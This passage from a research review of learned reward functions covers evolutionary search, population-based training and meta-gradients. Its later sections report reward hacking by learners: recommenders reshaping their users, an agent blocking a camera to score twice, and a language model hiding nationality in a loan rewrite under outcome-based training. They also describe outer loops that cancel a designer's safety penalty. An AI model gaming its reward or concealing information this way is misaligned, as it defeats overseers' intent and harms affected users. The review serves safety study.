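When the goal was winning, the search selected the obvious reward function, which gives 1 when the ball is past the opponent and 0 otherwise. When the goal was cooperation, it selected a reward function that also rewards the agent while the ball is past the opponent, which happens only when a rally has just ended. The resulting agent won about twice as many points from its supposed partner as an agent rewarded only for keeping the ball in play. Points lasted equally long on average with both reward functions, and the simpler one did better in five of the eight tests. Muszyński and colleagues find that the search selects the same reward functions no matter when each one enters, but for cooperation the result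 seems to depend on when the search stops.

When the goal was to lose, the search selected a reward of 0 everywhere, which is unrelated to losing because every policy earns the same return. The agent learned nothing useful and lost nearly every point, while an agent that moved at random lost 981 points and won 64. Playing badly was enough to score well, so the outer objective could not distinguish a reward that teaches an agent to lose from one that teaches it nothing. In a version of the game where an idle paddle wins, this reward would give the agent no reason to start losing.

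A noisy test can also eliminate a good reward. As a baseline, Muszyński and colleagues trained an agent with a reward of 1 only when it scored, the most direct translation of winning. The agent averaged 361 points, more than with any of the eight candidate rewards, but in the test at 3 million steps it was stuck in the lower part of the screen and scored none. They calculate that a bad test like this would keep the reward out of the final round 39% of the time.

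### Deriving the reward instead

In Pong the opponent stayed the same. If the other agents also learn or evolve, even a perfect search may find no stable best reward. Abrantes, Abrantes and Oliehoek (2020), in *Mimicking Evolution with Reinforcement Learning*, adapt Singh and colleagues' formula to many agents and note that each agent's environment includes the policies of all the others. When those policies change, the behaviour that leads to high fitness changes too, and so does the best reward. For example, a reward for rushing to the nearest food may be best while rivals are slow but become a bad one once they all rush there too. Abrantes and colleagues therefore say that the evolution of rewards has no clear fixed point to converge to. They say this informally, without proof, and some populations may well settle down.

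They instead derive a reward function from what fitness means, without a search. They call a reward function aligned with evolution when maximising the reward leads to maximising the agent's fitness. In their view, evolution favours genes that survive and copy themselves, and agents are only the carriers, so the reward should count copies of the agent's genes, wherever they are.

Suppose every agent carries $N$ genes. The kinship of agents $i$ and $j$, written $k(g^i, g^j)$, is the fraction of positions at which their genomes $g^i$ and $g^j$ have the same gene. The number of copies of agent $i$'s genes alive at time $t$, measured in whole genomes, is then

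$$K_t = \sum_{j \in \mathcal{A}_t} k(g^i, g^j),$$

where $\mathcal{A}_t$ is the set of living agents, including $i$ itself while it lives. If the only others alive are a child that shares three quarters of its genes and a stranger that shares none, $K_t$ is 1.75.

At each step $t$ that the agent survives, it receives $K_{t+1}$. If it is dead by time $T$, its final reward, at step $T-1$, is the discounted sum of all later values of $K$. Adding these up from step 0 gives

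$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-2} \gamma^t K_{t+1} + \gamma^{T-1} \sum_{t=T}^{\infty} \gamma^{t-T} K_t = \sum_{t=1}^{\infty} \gamma^{t-1} K_t.$$

The time of death $T$ drops out of the formula. An agent that maximises this return maximises the discounted sum, over all future times, of the number of copies of its genes in the population, and its own death matters only through its effect on that sum. The reward function can stay fixed while the other agents change, because it refers directly to gene copies, not to food, safety or anything else that happens to produce them.

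The derivation assumes that something outside the agent knows every genome and what happens after the agent dies, so the method works only in simulation, as Abrantes and colleagues acknowledge. Looking ahead also adds a lot of computation. With at most 100 agents, a discount factor of 0.9 and an allowed error of 0.1, the simulation must run for 88 more steps after a death. Abrantes and colleagues therefore estimate the final reward from the learned values of surviving relatives instead. The discount also gives distant descendants little weight.

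Using the expected number of copies as the reward is also questionable. A gambler who maximises expected wealth may accept bets that lead to almost certain ruin, and maximising the expected number of copies could likewise drive a family of genes extinct. Abrantes and colleagues suggest trying a reward based on the growth rate instead.

Abrantes and colleagues also say that their reward is always aligned but may not be optimally aligned, meaning another reward might train fitter agents. Their experiments suggest this too. The reward arrives late, because relatives take a while to starve after a family gathers too little food. To speed up training, they sometimes replaced it with a reward for the food that relatives collected. With the original reward, agents developed the same behaviours less steadily.

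Those behaviours appeared in a grid world where five founding families gathered food, fought and reproduced. Agents first learned to survive, then to reproduce, then to spare their kin. Finally, old infertile agents let younger relatives kill and eat them, which passed their food on to agents that could still have offspring. When the experimenters blocked attacks within one family, that family ended up smaller. The reward led to high fitness, as intended, but a designer who wanted the old to be safe would have needed a different outer objective.

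For comparison, Abrantes and colleagues evolved agents with CMA-ES, a standard evolutionary algorithm. The CMA-ES families soon died out when they shared a world with families trained on the derived reward. But CMA-ES evolved the agents' policies directly, without a reward function, so the experiment doesn't compare a derived reward with a searched one.

### Rewards for helping relatives

In *Inclusive Fitness as a Key Step Towards More Advanced Social Behaviors*, Rosseau, Avalos and Nowé (2025) reward each agent with its own payoff plus the payoffs of others, each weighted by the fraction of genes the two agents share. Biologists call this way of counting the success of relatives inclusive fitness.

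Suppose an agent can give up $c$ of its own payoff to raise another agent's payoff by $b$. If both agents care only about their own payoffs, neither will help, although both would be better off if both did. This is the prisoner's dilemma. If the agents have the inclusive reward and share a fraction $h$ of their genes, helping changes an agent's reward by $hb - c$, so it is worthwhile exactly when $hb > c$, which biologists call Hamilton's rule. For agents that share three quarters of their genes, $b$ must be more than 4/3 of $c$.

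Rosseau and colleagues tested this with 64 Q-learning agents, one for each possible genome of six two-valued genes. The agents could recognise their opponents but not see their genomes. They learned to help opponents whose relatedness was above about the threshold that Hamilton's rule predicts. Without the inclusive reward, they never helped. Because the rule follows from the reward by simple arithmetic, the experiment mainly confirms that these agents can learn the best action in a one-step game. It gives little evidence about longer tasks, where an agent may not be able to tell how its actions affect its relatives.

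Rosseau and colleagues plan to study open-ended worlds next, and they propose three rewards for them. Each is meant to capture evolutionary success but defines fitness differently. The first counts the distinct genomes still alive, weighted by kinship. The second counts births minus deaths, with the same weights, and the third counts all living copies, as Abrantes and colleagues do. Suppose ten agents with identical genomes are alive, with no other relatives, and nine die in one step. Under the first definition, the reward per step stays at 1, so an agent trained on it would have no direct reason to save the nine. Under the second, the survivor gets a single penalty of 9, and under the third, the reward per step falls from 10 to 1.

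## What does population-based training select for?

Unlike most of the searches described so far, population-based training (PBT) passes on trained agents as well as rewards, so the whole search takes about as long as a single training run. But this also means that the outer loop selects what agents have learned, along with the rewards they learned it from.

A search for the can robot's reward could follow the algorithm in *Population Based Training of Neural Networks* like this.

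1. The program starts 20 robots in parallel. Each has its own random network weights and its own settings, which here include the weights of the terms in its reward.
2. Each robot trains by ordinary reinforcement learning for a fixed interval. In the paper's own reinforcement learning experiments, this was 1 to 10 million steps.
3. The program scores every robot on the outer objective, cans in the bin.
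4. It overwrites the networks and settings of the four lowest-scoring robots (the bottom fifth) with those of robots drawn at random from the top fifth.
5. It multiplies each copied setting by 1.2 or 0.8, at random. A reward of 0.05 for entering a new room becomes 0.06 or 0.04.
6. Training resumes, and the cycle repeats. At the end, the program returns the robot with the highest score.

A toy example in the same paper shows how copying can improve the result. The goal is to maximise 1.2 − (θ₀² + θ₁²), but each learner can only follow the gradient of 1.2 − (h₀θ₀² + h₁θ₁²), where h₀ and h₁ are its settings. Two learners start at θ₀ = θ₁ = 0.9, one with settings (1, 0) and the other with (0, 1). Trained separately, each brings one coordinate to 0 and never changes the other, so both end with a score of about 0.4. If the weaker learner copies the stronger one every four steps and slightly perturbs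 its settings, they reach the maximum of 1.2. Most of the improvement comes from the copying, and the perturbations add little.

In a set of 3D game levels, copying both networks and settings worked better than copying either alone. Agents trained throughout with the settings that PBT ended on did worse than agents whose settings changed along the way. Those were settings such as the learning rate, but on Atari games PBT also tuned the weight of an intrinsic reward. If rewards behave in the same way, a fresh agent trained only on the final reward of a PBT run might turn out quite differently from the agent that the run produced, which was trained on a series of rewards. A guarantee about the final reward would then tell us little about the agent from the run.

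PBT is also greedy, because it copies whichever agents score well now. *Faster Improvement Rate Population Based Training* (2021) points out that good hand-tuned schedules often keep the learning rate high for much of training, and that PBT can produce worse networks than these schedules do. PBT could similarly discard a reward function whose benefits appear late. Sorg's fishing agent earned little while it learned to fish, so PBT might have overwritten it before it caught up.

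Population-based training is still in use. *Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models* (2026) applies it to language models trained by reinforcement learning on tasks with automatically checkable answers. The theory is less developed. *Two-Time-Scale Learning Dynamics* (2026) describes a very large population with equations like those of statistical physics and leaves the effects of finite population size to future work.

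### Rewards for capturing flags

The best-known use of PBT on rewards is the capture-the-flag system of Jaderberg and colleagues. Two teams of two play for five minutes on a randomly generated map. A player scores by taking the opponents' flag and carrying it back to base, and can tag an opponent to send them back to their base. Agents rewarded only for the final result learned nothing.

Jaderberg and colleagues therefore gave each agent its own rewards for 13 game events, such as picking up a flag or being tagged. They trained 30 agents together for about 450,000 games. From time to time, the program compared two agents by their estimated chance of beating each other, with a threshold of 70%, and the losing agent received a copy of the winner's network, rewards and settings. Each copied value then had a 5% chance of rising or falling by 20%. After a change, an agent played 1,000 games before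 the next one.

The researchers randomized the size of the initial rewards but made them positive for good events and negative for bad ones. A 20% change can't reverse a number's sign, so the search could adjust the penalty for losing a flag but never turn it into a reward. This search space is much narrower than that of genetic programming, and it excludes some of the stranger rewards that a search might otherwise find.

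Jaderberg and colleagues plot how three of the 13 rewards changed during training. Early on, agents had a large reward for picking up the opponents' flag. That reward later shrank, while the reward for tagging an opponent and the penalty for an opponent's capture both doubled. Agents also defended their own base more towards the end, which is consistent with the larger penalty.

Two sets of agents trained with PBT differed only in their rewards. One set had the game's standard points as a fixed reward, and the other had evolved rewards. On a version of the game without opponents, which neither set had trained on, the agents with fixed rewards scored 14 flags per match and those with evolved rewards scored 23. Some of this gain may come from a richer starting point rather than from evolution, because the evolved rewards covered all 13 events from the start, while the standard points give nothing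 for seven of them and contain no penalties.

The full system, which also had a memory that worked at two speeds, scored 37 flags in the same test. In the normal game, pairs of its agents captured an average of 16 more flags per game than pairs of human players.

### Two tests of short-sightedness

Winning a video game is a fairly harmless outer objective. But PBT copies agents that score well even if they raised their scores through behaviour that the designers meant the inner loop not to learn. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) examines one kind of such behaviour.

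Krueger and colleagues' main example is a system that recommends news articles and is scored by how accurately it predicts users' clicks. It can raise its score by predicting better or by changing its users, for instance by driving away those whose clicks are hard to predict. They call a change in a learner's inputs that the learner itself causes "auto-induced distributional shift". An incentive for such a shift is present whenever the shift would raise performance. The incentive is "hidden" if the learner would not learn to exploit it more often than chance, even with unlimited capacity and experience.

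An obvious way to hide the incentive is to make the learner myopic by training it only on the present reward. Changing the users increases reward only later, so a myopic learner should have no reason to do it. Krueger and colleagues built two simple tests of whether this works. In each, a learner can give up some performance now to perform better at the next step, and it passes if it doesn't make that trade.

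In the prediction test, a learner predicts two random numbers at each step, and its loss is the squared error. Both numbers average 0, so predicting 0 for both minimizes the expected loss at the current step. But if the learner predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number will be exactly 0 at the next step. A prediction just above 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the current step's expected loss and removes the first number's variance from the next step's. This lowers the loss over time if that variance is above 0.25.

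The other test is a prisoner's dilemma in which the agent plays against its own previous action, which it cannot observe. It receives these rewards:

| Previous action | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 1/2 | 0 |

Defecting earns the agent 1/2 more than cooperating at the present step, whatever it did before, but cooperating earns it 1 more at the next step. An agent that always cooperates gets 0 per step and one that always defects gets −1/2, but a truly myopic agent will still defect. Krueger and colleagues trained the agent with REINFORCE, a method that makes rewarded actions more likely, and set the discount factor to 0 so that later rewards had no weight.

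Without an outer loop, the learners passed both tests almost every time. Krueger and colleagues then added PBT, which tuned only the learning rate and scored each learner by its reward (or, in the prediction test, its negative loss) at the last step of each interval. So neither loop added up rewards over time, and the measure of performance had not changed. Yet many learners now failed, by predicting more than 0.5 or by cooperating.

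Failures were more common with large populations and short intervals between rounds of copying. Population sizes in the dilemma ranged from 10 to 1,000 agents. A large population is more likely to contain an unusual agent that does very well by cooperating, which PBT then spreads. Short intervals give the outer loop more chances to counteract the inner loop, which keeps pushing each agent back towards defection.

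### Why copying favours cooperation

The outer loop's longer horizon does not fully explain the failures, because learners also failed when the interval was a single step, which gives PBT no longer a horizon than the agents have. Krueger and colleagues begin an example with five agents, no inner learning and copying after every step. All five agents cooperate at first, and then agent 1 switches to defection. The payoffs determine what happens next, except for the choice between tied agents.

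| Step | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agents 3 to 5 | Copying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | defects, 1/2 | cooperates, 0 | cooperate, 0 | 2 copies 1 |
| 2 | defects, −1/2 | defects, 1/2 | cooperate, 0 | 1 copies 2 (no change) |
| 3 | defects, −1/2 | defects, −1/2 | cooperate, 0 | 1 copies 3 |
| 4 | cooperates, −1 | defects, −1/2 | cooperate, 0 | 1 copies 3 (no change) |
| 5 | cooperates, 0 | defects, −1/2 | cooperate, 0 | 2 copies 3 |

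Defection spreads to one more agent and then dies out. An agent gains from defecting only at the step when it switches, because after that it plays against its own earlier defection. PBT compares agents with one another, and agents that cooperate now score higher on average because they have mostly cooperated before. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of an agent's present action from the effect of the situation its earlier actions created.

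Krueger and colleagues therefore propose two mechanisms: a longer time horizon and this correlation between an agent's current policy and its situation. They tested each mechanism with an algorithm that lacks the other.

The longer-horizon experiments used REINFORCE instead of PBT in the outer loop, to maximise total reward over the interval. Agents cooperated only when the interval was longer than one step. Outer loops other than PBT can therefore also produce agents that are not short-sighted.

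For the correlation, Krueger and colleagues used Q-learning with a discount factor of 0 and no outer loop. The agent acted at random 10% of the time and otherwise chose the action with the higher estimated reward. If both previous actions were equally common, defecting would average 0 and cooperating −1/2, and the agent would learn to defect. But an agent that keeps cooperating mostly receives 0, the reward for cooperating twice in a row, while one that keeps defecting mostly receives −1/2. In 10 of 30 runs, the two estimates stayed close together at about −0.07 and the agent cooperated most of the time. All 30 runs started with a favourable first state and an artificial memory of a bad defection, and without these the agent always learned to defect. The result shows that a discount factor of 0 does not guarantee myopic behaviour, but not that failures are common in ordinary use.

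### A simulated news site

Krueger and colleagues also simulated the news site, with ten types of user and ten types of article. At each step, a user arrives and the recommender, a small neural network, picks the article at the top of the page. The user then clicks on an article. Users of that type become more or less likely to return depending on how much they like the top article, and their interest in its topic always grows. The recommender's training takes neither effect into account.

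Every ten steps in this experiment, PBT replaced the networks of the less accurate recommenders in a population of 20 with copies of the more accurate ones' networks. It changed no settings, so any effect came only from selection on what the networks had learned.

With PBT, accuracy rose faster, the mix of users and their interests changed faster, and interests changed more overall. After a few hundred steps, the site usually had only one type of user left. Users also changed without PBT, because Krueger and colleagues built the simulation that way. Hiding an incentive removes the pressure towards a behaviour, but the behaviour can still occur as a side effect.

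When Krueger and colleagues compared recommenders of equal accuracy, PBT increased the shift only above about 60% accuracy. At low accuracy, the recommenders trained with PBT changed their users less than the others did. They take this to mean that only fairly strong learners can exploit the incentive. If so, a test on weak learners could miss the problem. But users are also easier to predict when a site has only one type, so high accuracy may partly result from the shift. The 60% figure depends on the details of this simulation. The overall results also required that user types start out about equally common and that the mix of users change faster than their interests.

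### Rotating the learners

Krueger and colleagues propose "context swapping" as a remedy. Each learner normally has its own duplicate of the environment, but with context swapping it moves to the next duplicate after each step. If there are more learners than steps between rounds of copying, no learner returns to the same duplicate within that interval.

In the dilemma, an agent that cooperates still loses 1/2, but the benefit of 1 goes to the next agent to arrive. PBT ranks agents against each other, so cooperating helps a rival. This arrangement brought failures close to the level without PBT in both tests and prevented Q-learning's failures entirely. The main exception was a population of ten with copying after every step, where agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

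On the simulated news site, context swapping did not noticeably reduce the shift under PBT, and it made learning worse when PBT was not used. The duplicates start with the same users but diverge, so the best recommendations in one may be bad in another. Krueger and colleagues consider the method unsuitable for this setting. This is a serious limitation because the remedy is most needed in environments where learners can cause lasting changes.

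### Short-sighted rewards as a safety argument

The main current proposal for making agents safer through short-sightedness is Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA), from Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025). Each action earns its immediate reward plus an approval score, which is an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later. Training ignores everything that happens after the action. Farquhar and colleagues prove that such an agent, unlike an ordinary one, has no incentive to control later states or rewards. The agent therefore gains nothing from reward hacking that takes several steps to set up. It still has an incentive to manipulate the approval itself, and they stress that removing an incentive does not guarantee what the policy will do.

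The MONA paper also shows how the incentive can return. In one experiment, a language model had to rewrite a loan application without the applicant's nationality and then decide on the loan from the rewritten text. In the artificial data, nationality predicted the correct decision perfectly. The model learned to hide the nationality in the tone of its rewrite under ordinary reinforcement learning, but not under MONA. Another version kept MONA's short-sighted training but computed the approval score by letting a frozen model finish the task and checking its decision. Approval then depended on outcomes, and the model learned to hide the nationality again.

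PBT could reintroduce the selection for long-term outcomes that MONA removes from each agent's training. Suppose a developer trains 30 agents with MONA and regularly overwrites those that do worst on whole tasks. The theorem would still hold for each agent's own training, but an agent that happened to act early in ways that raised its later rewards would score higher, and the program would copy it. No one seems to have tested this combination. Some reward searches with language models keep the best checkpoint from each round, which applies a similar pressure, though probably a weaker one when there are few rounds. A claim that an agent is safe because its reward is short-sighted therefore has to account for every stage that copies, tunes or discards agents, and for the score each stage uses.

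Developers may well be tempted to add such a stage. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) studies a grid world in which an agent can block a camera and then score twice. In the original MONA results, ordinary training led to this hack 91.5% of the time. MONA with perfect approval never did, and its agent behaved as intended 99.9% of the time. Heath replaced the perfect approval with approval learned from data. The best run showed no hacking, but the agent behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time. These were short pilot runs, and longer training might close much of the gap. Until it does, selecting agents by their results is an easy way to get better ones, but the theorem does not cover that step.

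Language models raise a related question even without an outer loop, because their basic training scores only the prediction of the next token (a word or part of a word). *Scheming AIs* (2023) notes that this training also rewards computation that helps with later tokens, so it may reward a different horizon from the one the designer has in mind. *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (2023) speculates, without experimental evidence, that a model could act for the long term if it adopted a decision theory that favours cooperating with similar agents, including its own future copies. It might then accept a worse prediction now to make later text more predictable, much as in the tests.

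Researchers have now applied PBT to language models, but larger versions of the PBT tests do not seem to have appeared in 2025 or 2026. *Testing for consequence-blindness in LLMs using the HI-ADS unit test*, a post that shares an author with the 2020 paper, proposes running the dilemma on language models. A model that cooperates after reading a prompt might only be imitating people in its training data. The post's preferred test therefore trains the model further in the dilemma with short-sighted reinforcement learning. Cooperation after that would, according to the post, be fairly strong evidence of danger. Passing would be weaker evidence of safety, since a capable model might recognise the test, which is probably in its training data.

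## How are intrinsic rewards learned by gradient descent?

Evolution and population-based training find better rewards by trial and error. If the agent learns in smooth steps, a program can instead calculate the meta-gradient, which is how much a small change to each parameter of the reward would change the agent's score. The search then adjusts the parameters in the direction that raises the score, which is gradient descent with the sign reversed. If a neural network computes the reward, the search can adjust all its weights at once.

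### One step, worked through

Zheng, Oh and Singh (2018), in *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods*, derive the meta-gradient for an agent that learns by policy gradient, which means that it shifts its policy weights θ in the direction that raises its expected reward. Let η stand for the parameters of the intrinsic reward, $J^{in}$ for the expected return under that reward, and $J^{out}$ for the score on the outer objective. If the agent learns from the intrinsic reward alone, one update with step size α is

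$$\theta' = \theta + \alpha \nabla_\theta J^{in}(\theta, \eta).$$

The outer loop then scores the changed policy. Since η affects that score only through θ′, the chain rule gives

$$\nabla_\eta J^{out}(\theta') = \nabla_{\theta'} J^{out}(\theta') \cdot \nabla_\eta \theta', \qquad \nabla_\eta \theta' = \alpha \nabla_\eta \nabla_\theta J^{in}(\theta, \eta).$$

The first factor is the effect of the policy on the score, and the second is the effect of the reward on the policy. In the main version of the method, the agent learns from the sum of the task's reward and the intrinsic reward. The task's reward doesn't depend on η, so it drops out of the second factor.

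Suppose the can robot chooses once a day whether to enter a new room or stay where it is. It has a single weight θ and enters a new room with probability $p = 1/(1 + e^{-\theta})$. It finds 2 cans on average in a new room and 1 if it stays, so its average score is $1 + p$. The intrinsic reward is η for a new room and 0 for staying, so $J^{in} = \eta p$. The slope of $p$ with respect to θ is $p(1-p)$.

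1. The robot starts with θ = 0, so $p$ is 0.5 and the score is 1.5. The reward parameter η is 0.4 and α is 1.
2. The inner gradient is 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.1. After the update, θ′ is 0.1, $p$ is 0.525 and the score is 1.525.
3. A small increase in η would have raised θ′ by 0.25 times as much, and a small increase in θ′ would raise the score by 0.249 times as much.
4. The meta-gradient is the product, 0.062. With an outer step size of 1, η rises to 0.462. If the robot had learned from this reward, its score would have been 1.529.

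In this example, a larger η has the same effect as a larger α. The value the search finds therefore reflects how fast the robot should learn as well as how much a new room is worth.

In practice, the program estimates the second factor from the rewards the agent received in an episode, so a reward for something the agent never did contributes nothing to the estimate. If the reward is a neural network, its output for such cases still changes, but only because updates for other cases change the shared weights.

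### From planners to learners

Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent*, first applied gradient-based reward learning to agents that plan with a model of their environment and have no policy weights to learn. Planning turns a reward into behaviour, so they treat the reward's parameters as policy parameters. Their method adjusts the reward during a single agent's lifetime.

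They tested it on the foraging bird, starting from the designer's reward. When the reward could differ for every combination of observation and action, birds of all planning depths approached the best possible rate of eating. With a more compact reward, based on how recently the bird had visited each place, birds that planned three to five steps ahead reached the best rate sooner, but birds that planned fewer steps never reached it.

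Sorg and colleagues also prove that the reward parameters converge, with probability 1, to a set of stable points, each of which is typically a local optimum. The proof requires a fixed model of the environment, step sizes that shrink at a suitable rate, and a penalty that keeps the parameters from growing without limit. It also assumes that the starting state has no effect on long-run behaviour. The theorem doesn't bound how much better some other reward might be. It also doesn't cover the experiments, which used constant step sizes and no penalty, and in two of the four the agent learned its model during the experiment.

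Another of their theorems has an awkward consequence for alignment. However wrong the agent's model is, some reward will make a planner with that model follow any policy one likes. To get a planner that looks infinitely far ahead to score actions by a chosen function $C$, one sets

$$R(o,a) = C(o,a) - \gamma \sum_{o'} T(o' \mid o,a) \max_{a'} C(o',a'),$$

where $o$ is the current observation, $o'$ the next one, and $T$ the model's probability of the next observation. In one experiment, the bird's model left out the walls between the corridors. Learning took more than ten times as long, but the bird still reached the best rate. Because $T$ appears in the formula, this reward fits the errors of one particular model and could produce different behaviour with an accurate one.

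The 2018 method extended the approach to agents that learn their own policies with neural networks. Agents with a learned intrinsic reward did better than agents with the game score alone on all 15 Atari games tested, and by more than 10% on nine. This comparison favors the method, because Zheng, Oh and Singh report the best of 24 combinations of its two extra settings for each game. They also tested five simulated bodies whose task reward arrived only every 20 steps, and the learned reward improved performance on four but reduced it on the fifth, a four-legged "ant". An intrinsic reward of zero would have done no harm, but a gradient search may not find it.

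In another test on the same bodies, only the outer loop used the task's reward, and the agents trained on the learned reward alone. On three of the five bodies, they did about as well as agents that received both rewards. They did better on one and worse on the other. The learned reward could therefore replace the outer objective entirely in the inner loop. It kept changing as the agent learned, however, and the experiments did not test the final version on a new agent.

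### Rewards for a whole lifetime

Zheng and colleagues studied that question in 2020. Each of their agents starts with random weights and lives for a fixed number of episodes, and only the reward function carries over to the next agent. The outer objective is the task reward collected over the whole lifetime. The reward function is a recurrent neural network, which has a memory, and it takes as input the agent's entire history so far, including the task's rewards. They updated it 200,000 times, averaging each update over 64 lifetimes run in parallel.

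One of the test worlds is a room of 5 by 5 squares with three objects. At the start of each lifetime, the program draws a value for object A between −1 and 1, for B between −0.5 and 0, and for C between 0 and 0.5. These values stay fixed for 50 episodes, each ending when the agent reaches an object or after ten steps. The learned reward leads a new agent to try A and C in the first episodes and then keep returning to the better one, and it discourages B throughout.

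In another version, A and C swap values every 250 episodes. The learned reward turned negative a few episodes before the swap, while the agent was still doing the right thing. This made the agent's choices more random, so it adapted faster when the values changed. A person who saw only that penalty might conclude that the reward was faulty. The reward for an action depends on the agent's whole history, so no table of states and actions can describe this reward function.

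The transfer tests gave the reward from the three-object room to new kinds of agent.

- Some agents had their controls reversed, so that "left" moved them right and "up" moved them down.
- Others had four diagonal moves in addition to the original four, which cuts the walk between opposite corners from eight moves to four.
- A third group learned by Q-learning, although the reward had come from training a different type of learner (actor-critic).

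The reward remained useful in all three cases. Zheng and colleagues also tested two methods that transfer a trained policy instead of a reward. Both did poorly with reversed controls, and neither can be applied directly to the other two changes. With the original controls, one of the two, RL², did better than the learned reward because its agents did not have to learn everything from scratch. The paper reports these results only as learning curves, without final scores, so it is hard to tell how much each change reduced performance.

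The reward transferred because it depends on how the agent's situation changes, whichever action caused the change. This is good evidence that a selected reward can still work after a modest change of learner. But the room, the objects and the range of values stayed the same, and none of the new agents was a much stronger learner or had a longer life. Sorg's worm-eating reward became a bad one when the agent's life was longer.

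### Cancelling a bad hint

Gupta, Chandak and colleagues (2023), in *Behavior Alignment via Reward Function Optimization*, use the outer level as a safeguard. The designer supplies a primary reward $r_p$, which defines the task, and an auxiliary reward $r_{aux}$, which contains hints that may be wrong. The agent learns from a mixture,

$$r_\phi(s,a) = \phi_1(s,a) + \phi_2(s)\, r_p(s,a) + \phi_3(s)\, r_{aux}(s,a),$$

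and the outer level adjusts the three φ functions. It scores the trained policy on the primary reward alone, with a small penalty that favours mixtures giving prompt feedback. If the hints lead the agent astray, the outer level can reduce $\phi_3$ to zero or make it negative.

In a grid world, the primary reward was 100 for reaching the goal, and the hint was 50 for entering the central square. An agent that learns from the sum of the two can keep returning to the centre indefinitely, because three visits give more reward than reaching the goal (ignoring discounting). The outer level learned to penalise entering the centre.

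Gupta and colleagues also compared their method with the plain sum and with a form of shaping on two standard control tasks, balancing a pole on a cart and driving an underpowered car up a hill. Higher scores are better.

| Task | Auxiliary reward favours | Outer-level method | Plain sum | Shaping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pole | actions of a good policy | 487.2 | 498.9 | 9.0 |
| Pole | actions of a bad policy | 475.5 | 9.0 | 500.0 |
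| Car | actions of a good policy | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.00 |
| Car | high speed | 0.90 | 0.63 | 0.00 |

Bad hints made the plain sum fail on the pole task but lowered the outer-level method's score by only about 12 points. Shaping did best with the bad hints and failed with the good ones, which looks like an accident. These hints depend on the agent's action, so the proof that shaping preserves optimal policies does not apply. An agent that follows the hints at every step receives γ − 1 times the bonus, which is a small penalty. This penalty discourages the actions the hints recommend, whether those actions are good or bad.

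The safeguard protects only what the primary reward measures. If the can robot's primary reward counts cans and its auxiliary reward penalises taking half-full ones off desks, the outer level would learn to cancel the penalty because it lowers the can count. One of the experiments was much like this. A simulated cheetah had a primary reward for moving forward and an auxiliary penalty for the force it applied to its joints. When Gupta and colleagues quadrupled the penalty, the ordinary methods stopped making progress, while theirs still learned. This is useful if the high penalty was a mistake, but if the designer had set it to protect the motors, the outer level would have worked against the designer's intent. Its score would be the same in both cases.

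### Where the gradient misleads

Computing an exact meta-gradient requires backpropagating through every update of the agent's training. *Discovering Temporally-Aware Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2024) notes that memory limits make this impractical, so systems backpropagate through a window of updates far shorter than the training run. In the lifetime experiments, the window was five policy updates, although a lifetime can contain thousands. Zheng and colleagues partly compensated by training a second network to estimate the task reward remaining in the agent's life. The search can then credit exploration that leads to task reward many episodes later, but it still misses how the intrinsic reward affects the policy more than five updates later.

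A short window can reverse the direction of the search. Suppose that on the first day the robot finds 1 can if it stays and none if it enters a new room, but each new room it enters teaches it about the building and leads to 3 more cans later. If the outer score covers only the first day, it is $1 - p$, the meta-gradient at the same starting point is −0.062, and the search lowers the reward for new rooms. If the score also includes the later cans, it is $1 + 2p$ and the meta-gradient is +0.125.

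Gupta and colleagues avoid the window by assuming that the inner learner has converged. Its gradient is then zero and must stay zero when the reward changes slightly, which determines how far the policy weights must move. For example, if a learner climbs the curve $\eta\theta - \theta^2/2$, its weight θ converges to the peak at θ = η, so the full effect of η on the trained weight is 1. With a step size of 0.1, differentiating through one update gives an effect of 0.1, and through five updates 0.41, while the convergence method gives 1. But real agents often stop before they converge. To save time, the method also starts each round of training from the previous policy, so, as with population-based training, the final reward may suit an agent with that history better than a fresh one.

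Noise is another problem, because programs usually have to estimate the meta-gradient from trials. In the robot example, suppose the program uses one random choice to update the robot and another to score it. If the first choice is to enter a new room, θ′ becomes 0.2 and the estimate is 0.450 or −0.275, depending on the second choice. If the first choice is to stay, the estimate is 0. The true value is 0.062, and the estimate has the wrong sign about 23% of the time. Averaging over many lifetimes reduces this noise but takes more computation.

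The meta-gradient also depends on what the agent already does. If the robot enters new rooms only 1% of the time, both factors in the chain rule shrink to about 0.01, and the meta-gradient is roughly 600 times smaller, even though new rooms contain as many cans as before. Gradient descent could stall there, whereas an evolutionary search might happen to try a much larger η.

### When the search replaces the learning rule

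Oh, Hessel and colleagues (2020), in *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, used meta-gradients to learn the whole rule by which an agent updates itself. In their system, Learned Policy Gradient (LPG), the agent produces action probabilities π as usual, along with a vector $y$ of 30 numbers that have no preset meaning. A recurrent network reads six inputs at each step: the reward, whether the episode has ended, the discount factor, the probability of the chosen action, and the vector $y$ before and after the step. It outputs a number $\hat\pi$ and a target $\hat y$, and the agent's weights change in proportion to

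$$\mathbb{E}\left[\hat\pi\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s) - \alpha_y \nabla_\theta D_{KL}\big(y_\theta(s) \,\|\, \hat y\big)\right],$$

where $D_{KL}$ measures how far $y$ is from its target and $\alpha_y$ sets the weight of that term.

An ordinary policy gradient uses the return where LPG uses $\hat\pi$. In LPG, the designer still writes the environment's reward, and the outer objective is still the return it produces. But $\hat\pi$ determines whether an action becomes more or less likely, and it also depends on the agent's changing predictions. Anyone can see from a list of reward weights that a new room gives a reward of 0.05. In LPG, however, the same action in the same place, with the same reward, can have a different $\hat\pi$ early and late in training, so perhaps no fixed reward function would have the same effect.

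Researchers can still study such a rule. A simple network could recover ordinary estimates of future reward from the 30 numbers, so the rule had developed something like a standard concept that nobody built in. Because the search selected the rule only for performance, it isn't guaranteed to converge and could in principle cycle or diverge. In tests, though, two different starting points led to almost the same predictions. Meta-training tended to be very unstable without several stabilising terms. LPG was learned from only 15 small worlds, yet it trained agents that outperformed humans on 14 Atari games, though overall it remained behind a standard hand-designed algorithm.

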